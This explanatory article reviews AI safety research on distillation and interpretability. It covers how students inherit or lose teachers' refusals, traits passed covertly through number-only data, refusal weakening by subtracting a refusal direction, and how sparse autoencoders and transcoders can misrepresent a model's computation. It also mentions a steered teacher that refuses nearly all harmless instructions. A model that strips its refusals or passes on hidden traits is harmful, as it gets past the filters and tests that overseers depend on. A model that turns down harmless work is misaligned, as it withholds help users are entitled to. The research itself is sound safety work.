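A likely cause is that many of o1-mini's responses were borderline, such as careful discussions of a sensitive topic, rather than plain refusals. A judge model classed about a third of them this way. A small student may learn from these responses to engage with the topic without learning where the teacher stops. Removing them reduced or reversed the damage. All three students also got worse at school maths, by about 5 to 8 points, so some of the loss may be general forgetting.

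A student can also be less safe than both its teacher and its starting model. The student in the Gemma result was more than four times as vulnerable as either.

Students don't always inherit their teacher's over-caution either. *SafeSteer* (2026) describes a distillation method designed to strengthen refusals. The teacher is steered so strongly towards refusing that it turns down nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. The students learn to refuse harmful requests but still answer harmless ones.

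### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can also acquire traits that appear nowhere in its training text, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a teacher to love cats and then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They keep only the outputs made up entirely of numbers and separators, and train a student on them without the instruction about cats. After training, the student names cats more often when asked for its favourite animal.

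Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends heavily on how the student learns. Their experiments mostly used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights *W*₀ alone and learns a correction:

new weights = *W*₀ + (α / *r*) *BA*

*B* and *A* are thin matrices, α scales the correction, and the rank *r* limits how complex the correction can be. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank of 8 leaves about 66,000 numbers to learn instead of 17 million.

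The student named wolves in 9% of answers before training. After training on a teacher that favored wolves, it named them in 21% of answers at rank 8, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights. One plausible explanation is that a low-rank update cannot reproduce the teacher's number patterns separately from its preferences, so the student learns both.

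The trait also depended on the system prompt, the instructions given before a conversation. The student named wolves 50% of the time when tested with the same default prompt used in training, but 13% of the time when tested with no system prompt. This makes subliminal learning an unreliable way to transmit a trait, but a safety test with the wrong prompt could also miss a trait that was transmitted.

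Even if the effect is an artifact of LoRA, it matters because LoRA is very common. It may also occur with other methods. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in OpenAI models they fine-tuned through the company's service, and Nief and colleagues note that OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service works.

### How much lost safety reaches the student

A teacher might pass on a willingness to help with harmful requests in the same way as a harmless trait such as a love of wolves. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this willingness transfers. They weakened the refusals of two teachers, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by subtracting the refusal direction from their activations at several strengths. Each weakened teacher answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and they trained a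 fresh copy of the original model on its answers. They trained a control student on the normal teacher's answers to the same prompts.

They then gave every model 100 harmful requests and calculated the share of the teacher's lost safety that reached the student:

transfer = (weakened teacher's student − control student) / (weakened teacher − normal teacher)

Each term is the percentage of requests that model complied with. For the most weakened Qwen teacher, this gives (60 − 6) / (92 − 4) = 0.61.

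| Steering strength | None (control) | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama teacher | 1% | 14% | 45% | 94% | 97% |
| Llama student | 2% | 1% | 5% | 25% | 33% |
| Llama transfer | – | −0.08 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Qwen teacher | 4% | 23% | 59% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen student | 6% | 12% | 25% | 41% | 60% |
| Qwen transfer | – | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.61 |

The table omits the weakest setting, 0.05, where the teachers had changed too little to give a reliable ratio. The Llama students stayed safe until their teacher complied with nearly everything, while the Qwen students got steadily worse.

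Chance can't explain the large increases, but the exact ratios are uncertain because they rely on 100 prompts and one judge model. At the highest strength, 19% of the Llama teacher's outputs were degenerate. All the students were trained with a form of LoRA, so training all the weights might give different results.

It's also unclear how much of this transfer is subliminal. Full answers to harmless questions leave more room for visible clues than lists of numbers do. A teacher with weakened refusals might include fewer warnings or agree more readily, and the student could learn that style directly. The risk for a developer is much the same either way, since a filter that removes only harmful content would miss both the style and any subliminal signal.

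### What each model's results imply about the other

A safe student is weak evidence that its teacher is safe. At a strength of 0.15, König and colleagues' Llama teacher complied with 45% of harmful requests and its student with 5%. The student kept most of its starting model's safety training, so testing it mostly measured that training. An unsafe student doesn't mean its teacher is unsafe either, as the students of o1-mini show.

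The teacher's outputs are better evidence about the teacher than the student's outputs are. If the distillation data contains a harmful answer, the teacher can produce harmful answers. A lack of such answers means little if all the prompts were harmless.

A safe teacher is also weak evidence that its student is safe. A safe teacher still helps, because it is less likely to write harmful training examples, and König and colleagues' results suggest that a badly compromised teacher can make a student much worse. But further training can weaken the student's existing refusals with any teacher. Developers should therefore repeat the teacher's safety tests on the student, using both the system prompt from its training and the one it will have in deployment. Running the tests on the student before distillation too would show what the training changed.

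### Verifying the student and deploying it

The problem disappears if people use the student itself. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, did this for controllers, which are programs that repeatedly choose an action, such as which way to push a cart to keep a pole balanced on it. They trained a neural network to do the task, then distilled it into a decision tree. A tree for the cart might check whether the pole leans right and whether it is already swinging back, then choose a push.

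The VIPER method runs the current decision tree, records the situations it reaches, and looks up what the network would do in each. It then trains a new tree on the enlarged dataset, giving more weight to situations where a wrong action would do more harm. This partly solves the coverage problem, because the training data includes situations the tree itself causes.

A small decision tree is much easier to verify than a network, because each path through it leads to one fixed action. Bastani and colleagues proved that one tree never loses a simplified version of Pong and that another keeps the pole stable in the cart-pole task. The trees performed as well as the original networks. They didn't have to agree with the networks everywhere, because the proofs were about the trees, which would run in place of the networks.

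This also avoids most of the rounding problem, since a tree of this kind only compares inputs with stored thresholds and does no addition. The proof still depends on a mathematical model of the cart or the game, so Smith's objection about the moon applies too.

A small decision tree can't replace a chat model, but developers can follow the same principle by testing the student they release. Zhang and colleagues at China Unicom trained R1 and its six students further on about 50,000 examples of safe behaviour and reasoning, then tested them. Refusals of risky questions rose by 18% overall, with no significant loss of reasoning ability. These results apply to the new versions, which the team released, not to DeepSeek's originals or to compressed copies made later.

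## Do sparse autoencoder reconstructions behave like the model?

Sparse autoencoder reconstructions behave like the model on many inputs, but not reliably enough to treat a result about the reconstruction as a result about the model. When Anthropic put sparse parts throughout a small language model, the modified model's top choice for the next token matched the original's on half of the test prompts. Researchers can make the two match exactly on one prompt by adding back whatever the sparse parts missed, but they have to recalculate that correction for every new prompt.

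### Training a sparse autoencoder

A network can represent more concepts than an activation has numbers by giving each concept a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across many of the numbers, and letting the directions overlap. This is called superposition, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys the theory behind it. Superposition makes the individual numbers hard to interpret, and an SAE is an attempt to recover the directions.

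Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the general design. An encoder turns the activation *x* into a much longer list *h*, and a decoder turns *h* back into an approximation of *x*:

*h* = σ(*W*₁(*x* − *b*₂) + *b*₁)

*x̂* = *W*₂*h* + *b*₂

Training sets the matrices *W*₁ and *W*₂ and the vectors *b*₁ and *b*₂. The function σ turns most entries of *h* into zeros. Each remaining entry corresponds to an active feature, and the matching column of *W*₂ is that feature's direction. The reconstruction *x̂* is therefore a weighted sum of a few directions, plus a constant. For a model whose activations have a few thousand numbers, an SAE might have 16,000 or 131,000 features.

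Training minimizes the squared error plus a penalty *S* for using many features:

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *S*(*h*)

In a TopK SAE, σ keeps the *k* largest entries, so training needs no sparsity penalty. In a JumpReLU SAE, σ removes entries below a learned threshold, and the penalty is a constant λ times the number of active features. The primer in *Position* (2025) describes an older version that penalizes the total size of the entries instead.

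For example, an activation might have only two numbers, (3.0, 4.2), and a TopK SAE might have three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If the encoder uses the same directions and *b*₁ and *b*₂ are zero, the feature scores are 3.0, 4.2 and 0.6 × 3.0 + 0.8 × 4.2 = 5.16. With *k* = 1, only the third feature stays active. The decoder multiplies its direction by 5.16 and returns about (3.10, 4.13), with a squared error of 0.0144.

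The loss doesn't depend on what later layers do with the activation. If λ is 0.3, including a feature that reduces the squared error by only 0.25 raises the total loss. Training then pushes the SAE to leave that feature out, even if the model's answer depends on it.

### Two measures of quality

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the squared error with how much activations vary in the first place:

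FVU = average of ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² / average of ‖*x* − *x̄*‖²

where *x̄* is the average activation. An FVU of 0 means a perfect reconstruction, and 1 means that the SAE does no better than always returning the average. Because the formula squares the errors, an FVU of 0.1 is worse than it sounds. The typical error is then √0.1, or about 32%, as long as the typical distance between an activation and the average.

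Some papers divide the length of the error by the length of the whole activation, which can make the error look smaller than FVU does because the whole activation includes the part that all inputs share. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports a length ratio below 0.3 for every sparse layer in a chess model, but says only that the explained variance (1 − FVU) was above 0.6.

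The second measure is how much the model's loss increases when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. A language model's loss on a token is −ln of the probability it gave that token. Researchers run the model on ordinary text with and without the reconstruction and compare the average losses. They often convert the result to "loss recovered", a scale where 100% is the original loss and 0% is the loss after deleting the activation.

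Suppose the loss is 2.5 nats per token normally, 2.7 with the reconstruction, and 10 with the activation deleted. The loss recovered is (10 − 2.7) / (10 − 2.5), or 97%, but the added loss of 0.2 nats per token is still large. On text sampled from the original model, the expected added loss equals the KL divergence per token, so by Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any given next token can differ by up to 32 percentage points.

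Both measures are averages, so they can hide a large change in one decision. For example, a model's choice between refusing and complying might depend on the last of four numbers in an activation, and the SAE might drop that number because it is small.

| | Original | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | (10, −8, 5, 0.5) | (10, −8, 5, 0) |
| Refusal's lead in logits (4 × last number − 1) | 1 | −1 |
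| Probability of refusing | 73% | 27% |

The squared error is 0.25, and the squared length of the activation is 189.25. If the average activation is zero and the other errors are about this small, the FVU is about 0.0013. The model's loss on the refusal token rises by 1 nat, but if that is the only affected token in a thousand, the average loss rises by only 0.001 nats. The SAE looks nearly perfect on both measures, although it has turned a probable refusal into probable compliance.

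Other popular scores can mislead too. Some evaluations measure how well a description of a feature predicts when it is active, or how much the output changes when researchers edit the feature. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained SAEs on several such evaluations.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

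Researchers call an SAE's error, the part of an activation it leaves unexplained, its "dark matter". If this error were pure noise, nobody could predict it from the activation. Engels and colleagues tested this on published SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They used 150,000 activations to fit a matrix that, multiplied by the activation, came closest to the SAE's error, then tested it on 97,000 others.

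About half of the error vector was predictable in this way, as was more than 90% of the variation in its length. These figures vary between SAEs, from 15 to 72% for the vector and from 70 to 95% for the length. The more likely explanation is that the SAEs mostly fail to learn some large groups of directions. The reconstructions were also about 10% shorter than the activations, but if the matrix had only been correcting for that, the predicted error would have pointed the same way as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1. The actual similarity was about 0.5.

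Larger and smaller SAEs also reconstructed the same tokens worst. A developer could therefore train a simple probe to flag tokens where the reconstruction is probably poor.

In the middle layers of the Gemma models, when the SAEs were made wider but the number of active features per token stayed fixed, only the part of the error that the matrix could predict shrank. The nonlinear part, which the matrix could not predict, stayed about the same size, so it is harder to fix by enlarging SAEs. Choosing the active features with a slower, more careful method reduced the FVU by 3 to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part.

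Engels and colleagues then trained a new SAE on each part of the error. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. These differences are modest, so the two parts may not be completely different in kind. Both parts raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size, so neither is safe to ignore.

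Later work has not settled what SAE reconstruction errors contain. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that SAEs trained only on clinical text had a smaller error than general-purpose SAEs, and that a larger share of that error was nonlinear. This suggests that part of the linearly predictable error consists of specialized features that a general SAE has no room for. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) compared SAEs with sparse replacements for attention and found that both tended to have large errors on the same tokens. The paper suggests that these errors come from very rare features, or from structure in the activations that no small set of directions can capture.

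The part of an activation that an SAE leaves unexplained also matters for attempts to control a model. Cui, Shen and Yang (2026), in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, found that behaviour suppressed through SAE features can persist in that part.

Even the size of an SAE's error is a poor guide to how much it harms the model's performance. According to Engels and colleagues, a 2024 study found that SAE errors raised a model's loss more than random changes of the same length. Follow-up studies replaced the random changes with shifts along the difference between two real activations, and the gap in loss disappeared. So SAE errors are about as harmful as changes in directions the model uses, and more harmful than random noise.

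### Sparse parts throughout the model

An SAE reconstructs only one activation, so researchers use transcoders to follow a computation from prompt to answer. A transcoder predicts a feed-forward block's output from its input and can replace the block. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature takes its input from the activation at one layer and contributes to the predicted output of the feed-forward block at that layer and every later one. Their replacement model uses this transcoder in place of the feed-forward blocks and leaves attention unchanged.

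Ameisen and colleagues tested their replacement model against an 18-layer language model. With the largest transcoder, which had 10 million features, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. The prompts came from a varied set of text like the model's training data, but they kept only those where the original model predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence. Dropping the confident predictions made the test harder, because those have the widest margins over the second most likely token, while dropping the wrong predictions probably made it somewhat easier. Agreement on ordinary text could therefore be quite different from 50%.

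The same transcoder had an average reconstruction error of only 11.5%, with 88 features active per token. This illustrates how little a reconstruction score reveals about a model's choices. For the much larger Claude 3.5 Haiku, the best transcoder had 30 million features and an error of 21.7%.

The gap arises partly because errors build up across layers. The transcoder was trained on activations from the original model, but in the replacement model each layer receives activations altered by earlier errors. As a rough illustration, if each of the 17 replaced blocks had an independent 4% chance of changing the top token, the token would remain unchanged through all of them with probability 0.96¹⁷, or about 50%.

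Vision models show the same pattern. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that an image classifier performed nearly as well as usual when transcoders replaced only its late layers, but worse when they replaced every layer for every part of the image. Ordinary transcoders, one for each layer, did about as well as cross-layer ones.

A replacement model's score therefore depends on how many layers the tester replaces at once. Replacing one layer at a time keeps errors from building up, so reporting only that test may make a replacement model look much better than it is when it runs by itself. The score also depends on the training method. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split a small language model's weights into simple parts as an alternative to transcoders. They report that when the test set-up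 differed from the training set-up, this method was more robust than methods trained end to end, meaning on the whole model's output.

Whether the remaining error matters depends on the claim. *DifFRACT* (2026) describes replacing all 32 feed-forward blocks in an image generator, FLUX.1[schnell], without corrections. The pictures kept their composition, style and main objects, but their textures, sharp edges and small objects changed. A claim about the kind of scene the generator draws might well hold for the original model, but a claim that it never draws a certain small symbol would need to be tested on the original.

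### An exact match on one prompt

For a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues make all the replacement model's activations and logits match the original model's exactly. They run the original model on the prompt, record the difference between the transcoder's prediction and the true output at every layer and token, and add these differences, called error terms, to the replacement model. They also freeze attention, which means they copy how much each token draws on each earlier one from the original run instead of letting the replacement model calculate it. They likewise freeze the scaling factors that keep activations at a steady size.

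Suppose a block's true output is 5.0 and the transcoder predicts 4.6. Adding an error term of 0.4 makes the prediction exact. On another prompt, the true output might be 9.0 and the prediction 7.5. Adding the old error term gives only 7.9, and researchers can find the right correction, 1.5, only by running the original model again. The frozen attention doesn't transfer either, because researchers recorded it for the tokens of one text. A longer prompt has tokens with no recorded values.

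The exact match is therefore not evidence that the transcoder is accurate. A transcoder that always predicted zero would match just as well, with an error term of 5.0. The match also doesn't show that the two models reach the output by the same steps. Researchers add the corrections so that they can trace how features influence each other on that prompt. The size of the error terms shows how much of the computation the features leave unexplained. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, about 39% of the influence on the output traced back to error terms, by their stricter measure.

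Sometimes the error terms hide what a safety researcher wants to know. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing software in a prompt with scrambled letters and capitals, and the model refused. When they tried to trace the refusal back to the prompt, error terms made up nearly everything on the scrambled tokens, so they couldn't tell what had triggered it. They note that such prompts are unlike the transcoder's training data. Jailbreaks are often unusual in the same way, so reconstructions may be least informative on the prompts that matter most for safety.

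Freezing attention also leaves part of the computation unexplained. When the model correctly answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the tracing showed that the answer came from option B but not how the model identified that option as correct, because that happened in the attention the researchers had frozen.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recommends that researchers state how much of a model their analysis covers. A team that finds no deceptive mechanism after examining only the most influential tenth of the connections should report that result for those connections, not for the whole model.

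### Higher agreement in recent work

Newer transcoders appear to do far better than 50%. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report that replacement versions of four Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, had the same top token as the originals on 97.3 to 98.7% of prompts. They tested each model on 150 prompts, 50 for each of three memory tasks, so the two versions disagreed on only two to four prompts.

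The tests were too different to show that transcoders have improved by that much. The prompts followed fixed templates that stopped just before a particular word. In one task, the next word is one of four commands, such as ADD or DELETE. The models may be confident about many of these words, whereas Ameisen and colleagues removed confident predictions from their test.

Mao and colleagues also don't specify whether they used error terms when they measured agreement, although they use them elsewhere in the study. With error terms and frozen attention, only rounding should cause disagreements. The models ran in bf16, and Khatri found that changing the batch size in bf16 altered the first token in 2.1% of cases. Mao and colleagues found disagreement of 1.3 to 2.7%, so rounding alone might explain it. The 50% and 98% figures can't be compared until someone runs both sets of transcoders on the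 same prompts without error terms.

### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

A simplified model can also match the original almost perfectly in testing and then stop matching it on new kinds of input. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with small language models trained on strings of balanced brackets, such as ([]){}. The strings used 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep, and the models had to predict the closing brackets.

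Friedman and colleagues simplified the numbers that determine attention in the second of the model's two layers. One method kept only the directions along which those numbers varied most across 1,000 training examples. With as few as four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often disagreed with it.

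Another simplification made each token attend only to the earlier token with the highest score. The simplified model matched the original on familiar and new patterns, but was slightly more accurate on strings nested more than ten deep. A simplified model can therefore make the original look either worse or better than it is. Making it look better is more dangerous for safety, because a tester might approve the original for abilities that only the simplified model has.

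The results were similar for models trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplifying one attention component cut agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java, and to as little as 61% in languages the model had not seen. More deeply nested Java caused no such drop, so unfamiliar input doesn't always lower agreement.

These models were small and the simplifications were not SAEs, but the likely cause applies to SAEs too. A direction that varies little in familiar data contributes little to the average error, so a method that minimizes this error tends to drop it, like the last number in the refusal example. The model may still need that direction for unfamiliar inputs.

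### Predicting the effects of features

Researchers often use features to predict what will happen if they change a model. The results can depend heavily on the sparse network they choose. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) describes attempts to steer how open models write poetry by changing transcoder features. The same procedure made the intended output between 3.8 and more than 100,000 times as likely, depending mainly on the transcoder rather than the model. Even large ratios can mislead, because the output may still be unlikely. In one case it became 33,860 times as likely, but its probability was only 0.9%.

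The effect of removing several features at once is harder to predict. Suppose a model has two features that both support refusal, and each can partly compensate for the loss of the other. Removing either one alone lowers a refusal score by 1, but removing both lowers it by 5, more than the 2 predicted by adding the separate effects.

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, tested how well the separate effects of SAE features predict their combined effect. For each prompt, they removed hundreds of different combinations of the 16 most active features and recorded the change in the model's behaviour. On simple tasks such as copying a word or matching a verb to its subject, adding the separate effects usually ranked the combinations almost correctly. The average rank correlation was 0.978, or 0.996 when they also allowed for interactions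 between pairs. It was much lower, 0.587, when they added 16 published steering directions to Llama-3.1-8B in different combinations and measured the effect on exam questions. Allowing for interactions between pairs raised it to 0.779.

They also tested whether better reconstruction goes with better predictions, using six SAEs at the same place in Gemma-3 1B and three behaviours. The correlations between reconstruction error (FVU) and prediction error across prompts were practically zero, ranging from −0.11 to 0.03. A direct measure of how far the effects of features depart from a simple sum correlated more strongly with prediction error, at 0.20 to 0.43. This is partly to be expected, since the prediction errors come from the same sums.

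This is evidence against choosing an SAE for its reconstruction score when the aim is to predict the effects of removing features. But it comes from one small model, and Ma and colleagues always left the unexplained part of each activation in place, so a poor reconstruction couldn't damage the output directly. It does when *x̂* replaces *x*, so reconstruction quality may well matter more there. Developers who run a model on its reconstructions should therefore measure the behaviour they care about with the reconstructions in place.

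## Does a substitute with the same outputs work the same way?

A substitute can match the original's outputs on every test and still compute them differently, and the difference may show up only on untested inputs. Researchers have demonstrated this with two small networks whose workings they knew exactly. The evidence from large language models is less direct, but it suggests that sparse substitutes miss some of the model's steps and add steps that the model doesn't take.

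Suppose a chat model and a substitute built to imitate it both refuse every harmful request in a test set. Researchers trace the substitute's refusals and find that they depend on how much harm the request could cause. The original's refusals might instead depend on a few suspicious words that happen to appear in every harmful request in the set. If so, the original would comply with a harmful request reworded to avoid those words, while the substitute would still refuse it.

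A substitute is mechanistically faithful if it reaches its outputs by the same internal steps as the original. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares the problem to sorting, where many algorithms produce the same sorted list and you can't tell from the list which one was used. Barez and colleagues include "the proxy fidelity problem" among the open problems of interpretability research.

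Olah thinks researchers underestimated the problem when they moved from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE describes what an activation contains, so the description is valid if people can read its features and the features explain the activation. A transcoder replaces a calculation, and it can have readable features and accurate outputs but still be wrong about how the model gets from input to output.

### A transcoder that memorizes

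Olah's example is a layer that takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. It needs two simple units per number:

|*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*)

For *x* = −0.4, for example, ReLU(*x*) is 0 and ReLU(−*x*) is 0.4.

Olah trained a transcoder to imitate this layer on lists in which each number was either 0 or a random value between −1 and 1. The transcoder recovered the two units per number almost exactly. Olah then made one particular list, *p* = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), account for 5% of the training data. The new transcoder had an extra unit, which adds the following to the output:

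*p* × ReLU(λ *p*·*x* − *b*)

Here *p*·*x* is the sum of the first three numbers in the input, and λ and *b* are constants. If λ = 1 and *b* = 2, for example, the unit is active only when their sum is more than 2. For the input *p* the sum is 3, so the unit outputs *p*, which is the right answer. The original has no such unit and processes *p* like any other list.

The transcoder memorizes *p* because training penalizes active units. Processing *p* as the original does takes three active units, one for each 1, while memorizing it takes only one. Olah found that the amount of memorization depended on the frequency of *p* multiplied by the strength of the penalty.

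Real training text also contains repeated passages, such as software licences. A language model may have memorized some of these itself, and a transcoder unit that memorizes the same passages would then be faithful to the model. The output on a repeated passage is the same whether or not the model memorized it, so we can't tell from the output whether the unit is faithful.

### Matching the Jacobian

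Small changes to the input can show whether a substitute works the same way as the original. If the first number in *p* rises from 1 to 1.01, the original returns 1.01, 1 and 1 for the first three numbers, because each output depends only on its own input. The memorizing unit returns 1.01 for all three, because it responds to their sum.

The Jacobian is a table of these responses at a given input. The entry in row *i* and column *j* shows how much output *i* changes per unit change in input *j*. For the first three numbers of *p*, the original's Jacobian has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the memorizing unit's has ones everywhere.

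Olah proposes adding a penalty to the transcoder's training loss for differences between the two tables:

‖*J*(original) − *J*(transcoder)‖²

This is the sum of the squared differences between matching entries. In the example, six entries differ by 1, so the penalty is 6. For a real layer the calculation would be extremely expensive. In Gemma 3 4B, a layer's input and output each have 2,560 numbers, so the Jacobian has about 6.6 million entries for every token. Olah therefore uses a cheaper expression with the same average value:

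average over random vectors *v* of *K* ‖*J*(original)*v* − *J*(transcoder)*v*‖²

*K* is a constant, and *Jv* is the rate at which the output changes when the input moves in the direction *v*. Standard training software can compute *Jv* without building the whole table *J*.

With this penalty, the memorizing unit disappeared, although the units for the first three numbers still differed slightly from the original's.

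Olah describes two limits. First, a transcoder can improve its Jacobian match while largely avoiding the sparsity penalty by using a unit with large weights and a very negative bias. Such a unit is barely active but responds strongly to small changes. A sparsity penalty that comes closer to counting active units reduces the incentive to do this.

Second, matching the Jacobian perfectly may be undesirable in a real model, because features share neurons. If a feature is spread over ten neurons, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one large component for that feature and nine small ones for other things those neurons help represent. A transcoder that matched all ten would also copy the nine small ones, which are side effects of sharing neurons. Olah describes all of this as preliminary and has low confidence in it.

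### Two steps that become one

Transcoders have some protection against unfaithfulness because they imitate a model one layer at a time. Olah points out that if two sorting algorithms had to match in memory after every step, they would probably have to be the same algorithm. Cross-layer transcoders weaken this protection, because a feature at an early layer can write directly to the outputs of later layers.

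Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a network by hand to show what can go wrong. It computes (*a* XOR *b*) AND (*c* XOR *d*), where each input is 1 or −1 and XOR is true if its two inputs differ. The first layer has four units:

*e* = ReLU(*a* − *b* − 1)  
*f* = ReLU(*b* − *a* − 1)  
*g* = ReLU(*c* − *d* − 1)  
*h* = ReLU(*d* − *c* − 1)

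The second layer combines them:

*i* = ReLU(*e* + *f* + *g* + *h* − 1)

If *a* and *b* differ, either *e* or *f* is 1. If *c* and *d* differ, either *g* or *h* is 1. So *i* is 1 when both pairs differ, which happens for 4 of the 16 possible inputs, and 0 otherwise.

Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 inputs, with 32 features available in each layer. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, it reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly without activating any second-layer features, replacing the original two-step calculation with a one-step lookup table. It used only eight first-layer features. Four of them each detected one of the four true cases and wrote the answer directly to the second layer's output. The other four detected when one of the XORs was false.

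A set of ordinary transcoders, one for each layer, was equally accurate, but its second-layer features used *e*, *f*, *g* and *h*, as the original does. The sorting argument therefore fails for the cross-layer version, which had the right values after every layer but computed the final value from the inputs instead of the intermediate results.

The training loss favours the lookup table. Both solutions have zero reconstruction error, so their losses differ only in the sparsity penalty. This penalty is higher for the two-step solution because it needs additional active features in the second layer, while the lookup table gives an extra output to features that are already active.

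Some sparsity penalties also count how much a feature writes, but they still penalize one feature that writes to several layers less than separate features that write the same vectors. These penalties join a feature's outputs into one long vector and measure its length. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a total length of √4 = 2, while four features that each write one of those vectors have a combined length of 4. Lange and colleagues suggest adding up the lengths for each layer instead, which would remove this advantage. They had not tested this, and another researcher who tried something similar on Qwen 3 saw little difference in how active features were spread across layers.

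### Signs of the same bias in language models

Lange and colleagues then looked for this bias in real models. They trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer. In the cross-layer transcoder, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. In the ordinary transcoders, the number of active features was similar across layers.

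One experiment on Gemma 2 2B used published transcoders to measure how much the features in each layer contributed to the model's top prediction. Nearly all of the contribution came from the first two layers with the cross-layer transcoder, but it was spread fairly evenly across the layers with the ordinary ones.

Some of this shift is intentional. Models often repeat a feature across many layers, and cross-layer transcoders are meant to represent it only once. Anthropic's researchers found that this shortened the average path from input to output from 3.7 steps to 2.3. But on a prompt about Copenhagen, ordinary transcoders showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other. The cross-layer transcoder didn't show this interaction, so if the original model has it, the shorter path leaves out a real step.

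The two kinds of transcoder can also lead to different explanations of the same prediction. Lange and colleagues examined how Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" in the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell" from the MIT licence, a standard open-source software licence.

In the cross-layer transcoder, the prediction came mostly from features in the first two layers, which suggests the model simply memorized the text. In the ordinary transcoders, one group of features promoted forms of "sell" and another promoted present-tense verbs after a list of such verbs. This suggests the model combines general grammar with some memorization.

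The verb features responded to 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and to none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell" and caused a similar change in a licence the researchers had made up. They found no matching features in the cross-layer transcoder.

This favours the ordinary transcoders' explanation, because the verb features affected the original model's output. However, it doesn't show how much the model normally relies on those features for the MIT licence. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the cross-layer transcoder could be right in this case, since nobody knows the true mechanism.

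### Is correct prediction enough?

Researchers disagree about whether a result like the XOR one matters in itself. Some think the point of explaining a model is to predict what it will do, so they care about an unfaithful circuit only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. One suggested testing whether the substitute still matches the XOR network on inputs other than 1 and −1.

One possible substitute is a simple lookup table. It adds up the outputs of four units, one for each true case, such as ReLU(*a* − *b* + *c* − *d* − 3). Its answer is then compared with the original's.

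| *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* | Original, two steps | Lookup table, one step |
|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, −1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9, −0.9, 0.9, −0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2, −1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two give the same answer whenever all four inputs are between −1 and 1, so no test in that range can distinguish them. They can differ outside that range. In the last row, *e* is 2, which makes *i* positive even though *c* and *d* are equal. The transcoder that Lange and colleagues trained had more features, so it may fail on different inputs.

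Other researchers think faithfulness requires more than correct predictions. Repeated addition and long multiplication are different methods, but they give the same product for any two whole numbers, so a model's outputs would not show which one it uses, even on new inputs.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) similarly distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation produces the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, where its steps also match the model's internal mechanisms. The paper measures explanatory faithfulness by how closely the explanation's intermediate activations match the model's at each layer. This test may be too weak, because the cross-layer transcoder in the XOR example passes it on all 16 inputs. A stricter definition would also require each value to have the same source as in the model.

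A safety claim that is only about behaviour depends on correct prediction, but developers also change their models, and predicting the effect of a change may require the right mechanism. If a developer sets *e* to 0 in the original XOR network, the input (1, −1, 1, −1) no longer gives 1, because *i* needs both *e* and *g*. The lookup table would predict no change in *i*, because it computes *i* directly from the inputs.

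Faithfulness also matters for claims about the mechanism itself, such as a claim that a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer.

### How well the Jacobians agree

A transcoder can reproduce a layer's output accurately without finding the layer's true components. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a testbed in which those components are known. A transcoder reproduced the layer's output with a normalized error of only 0.01, but the vectors its features wrote had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, an angle of about 45 degrees. An SAE did worse, at 0.465.

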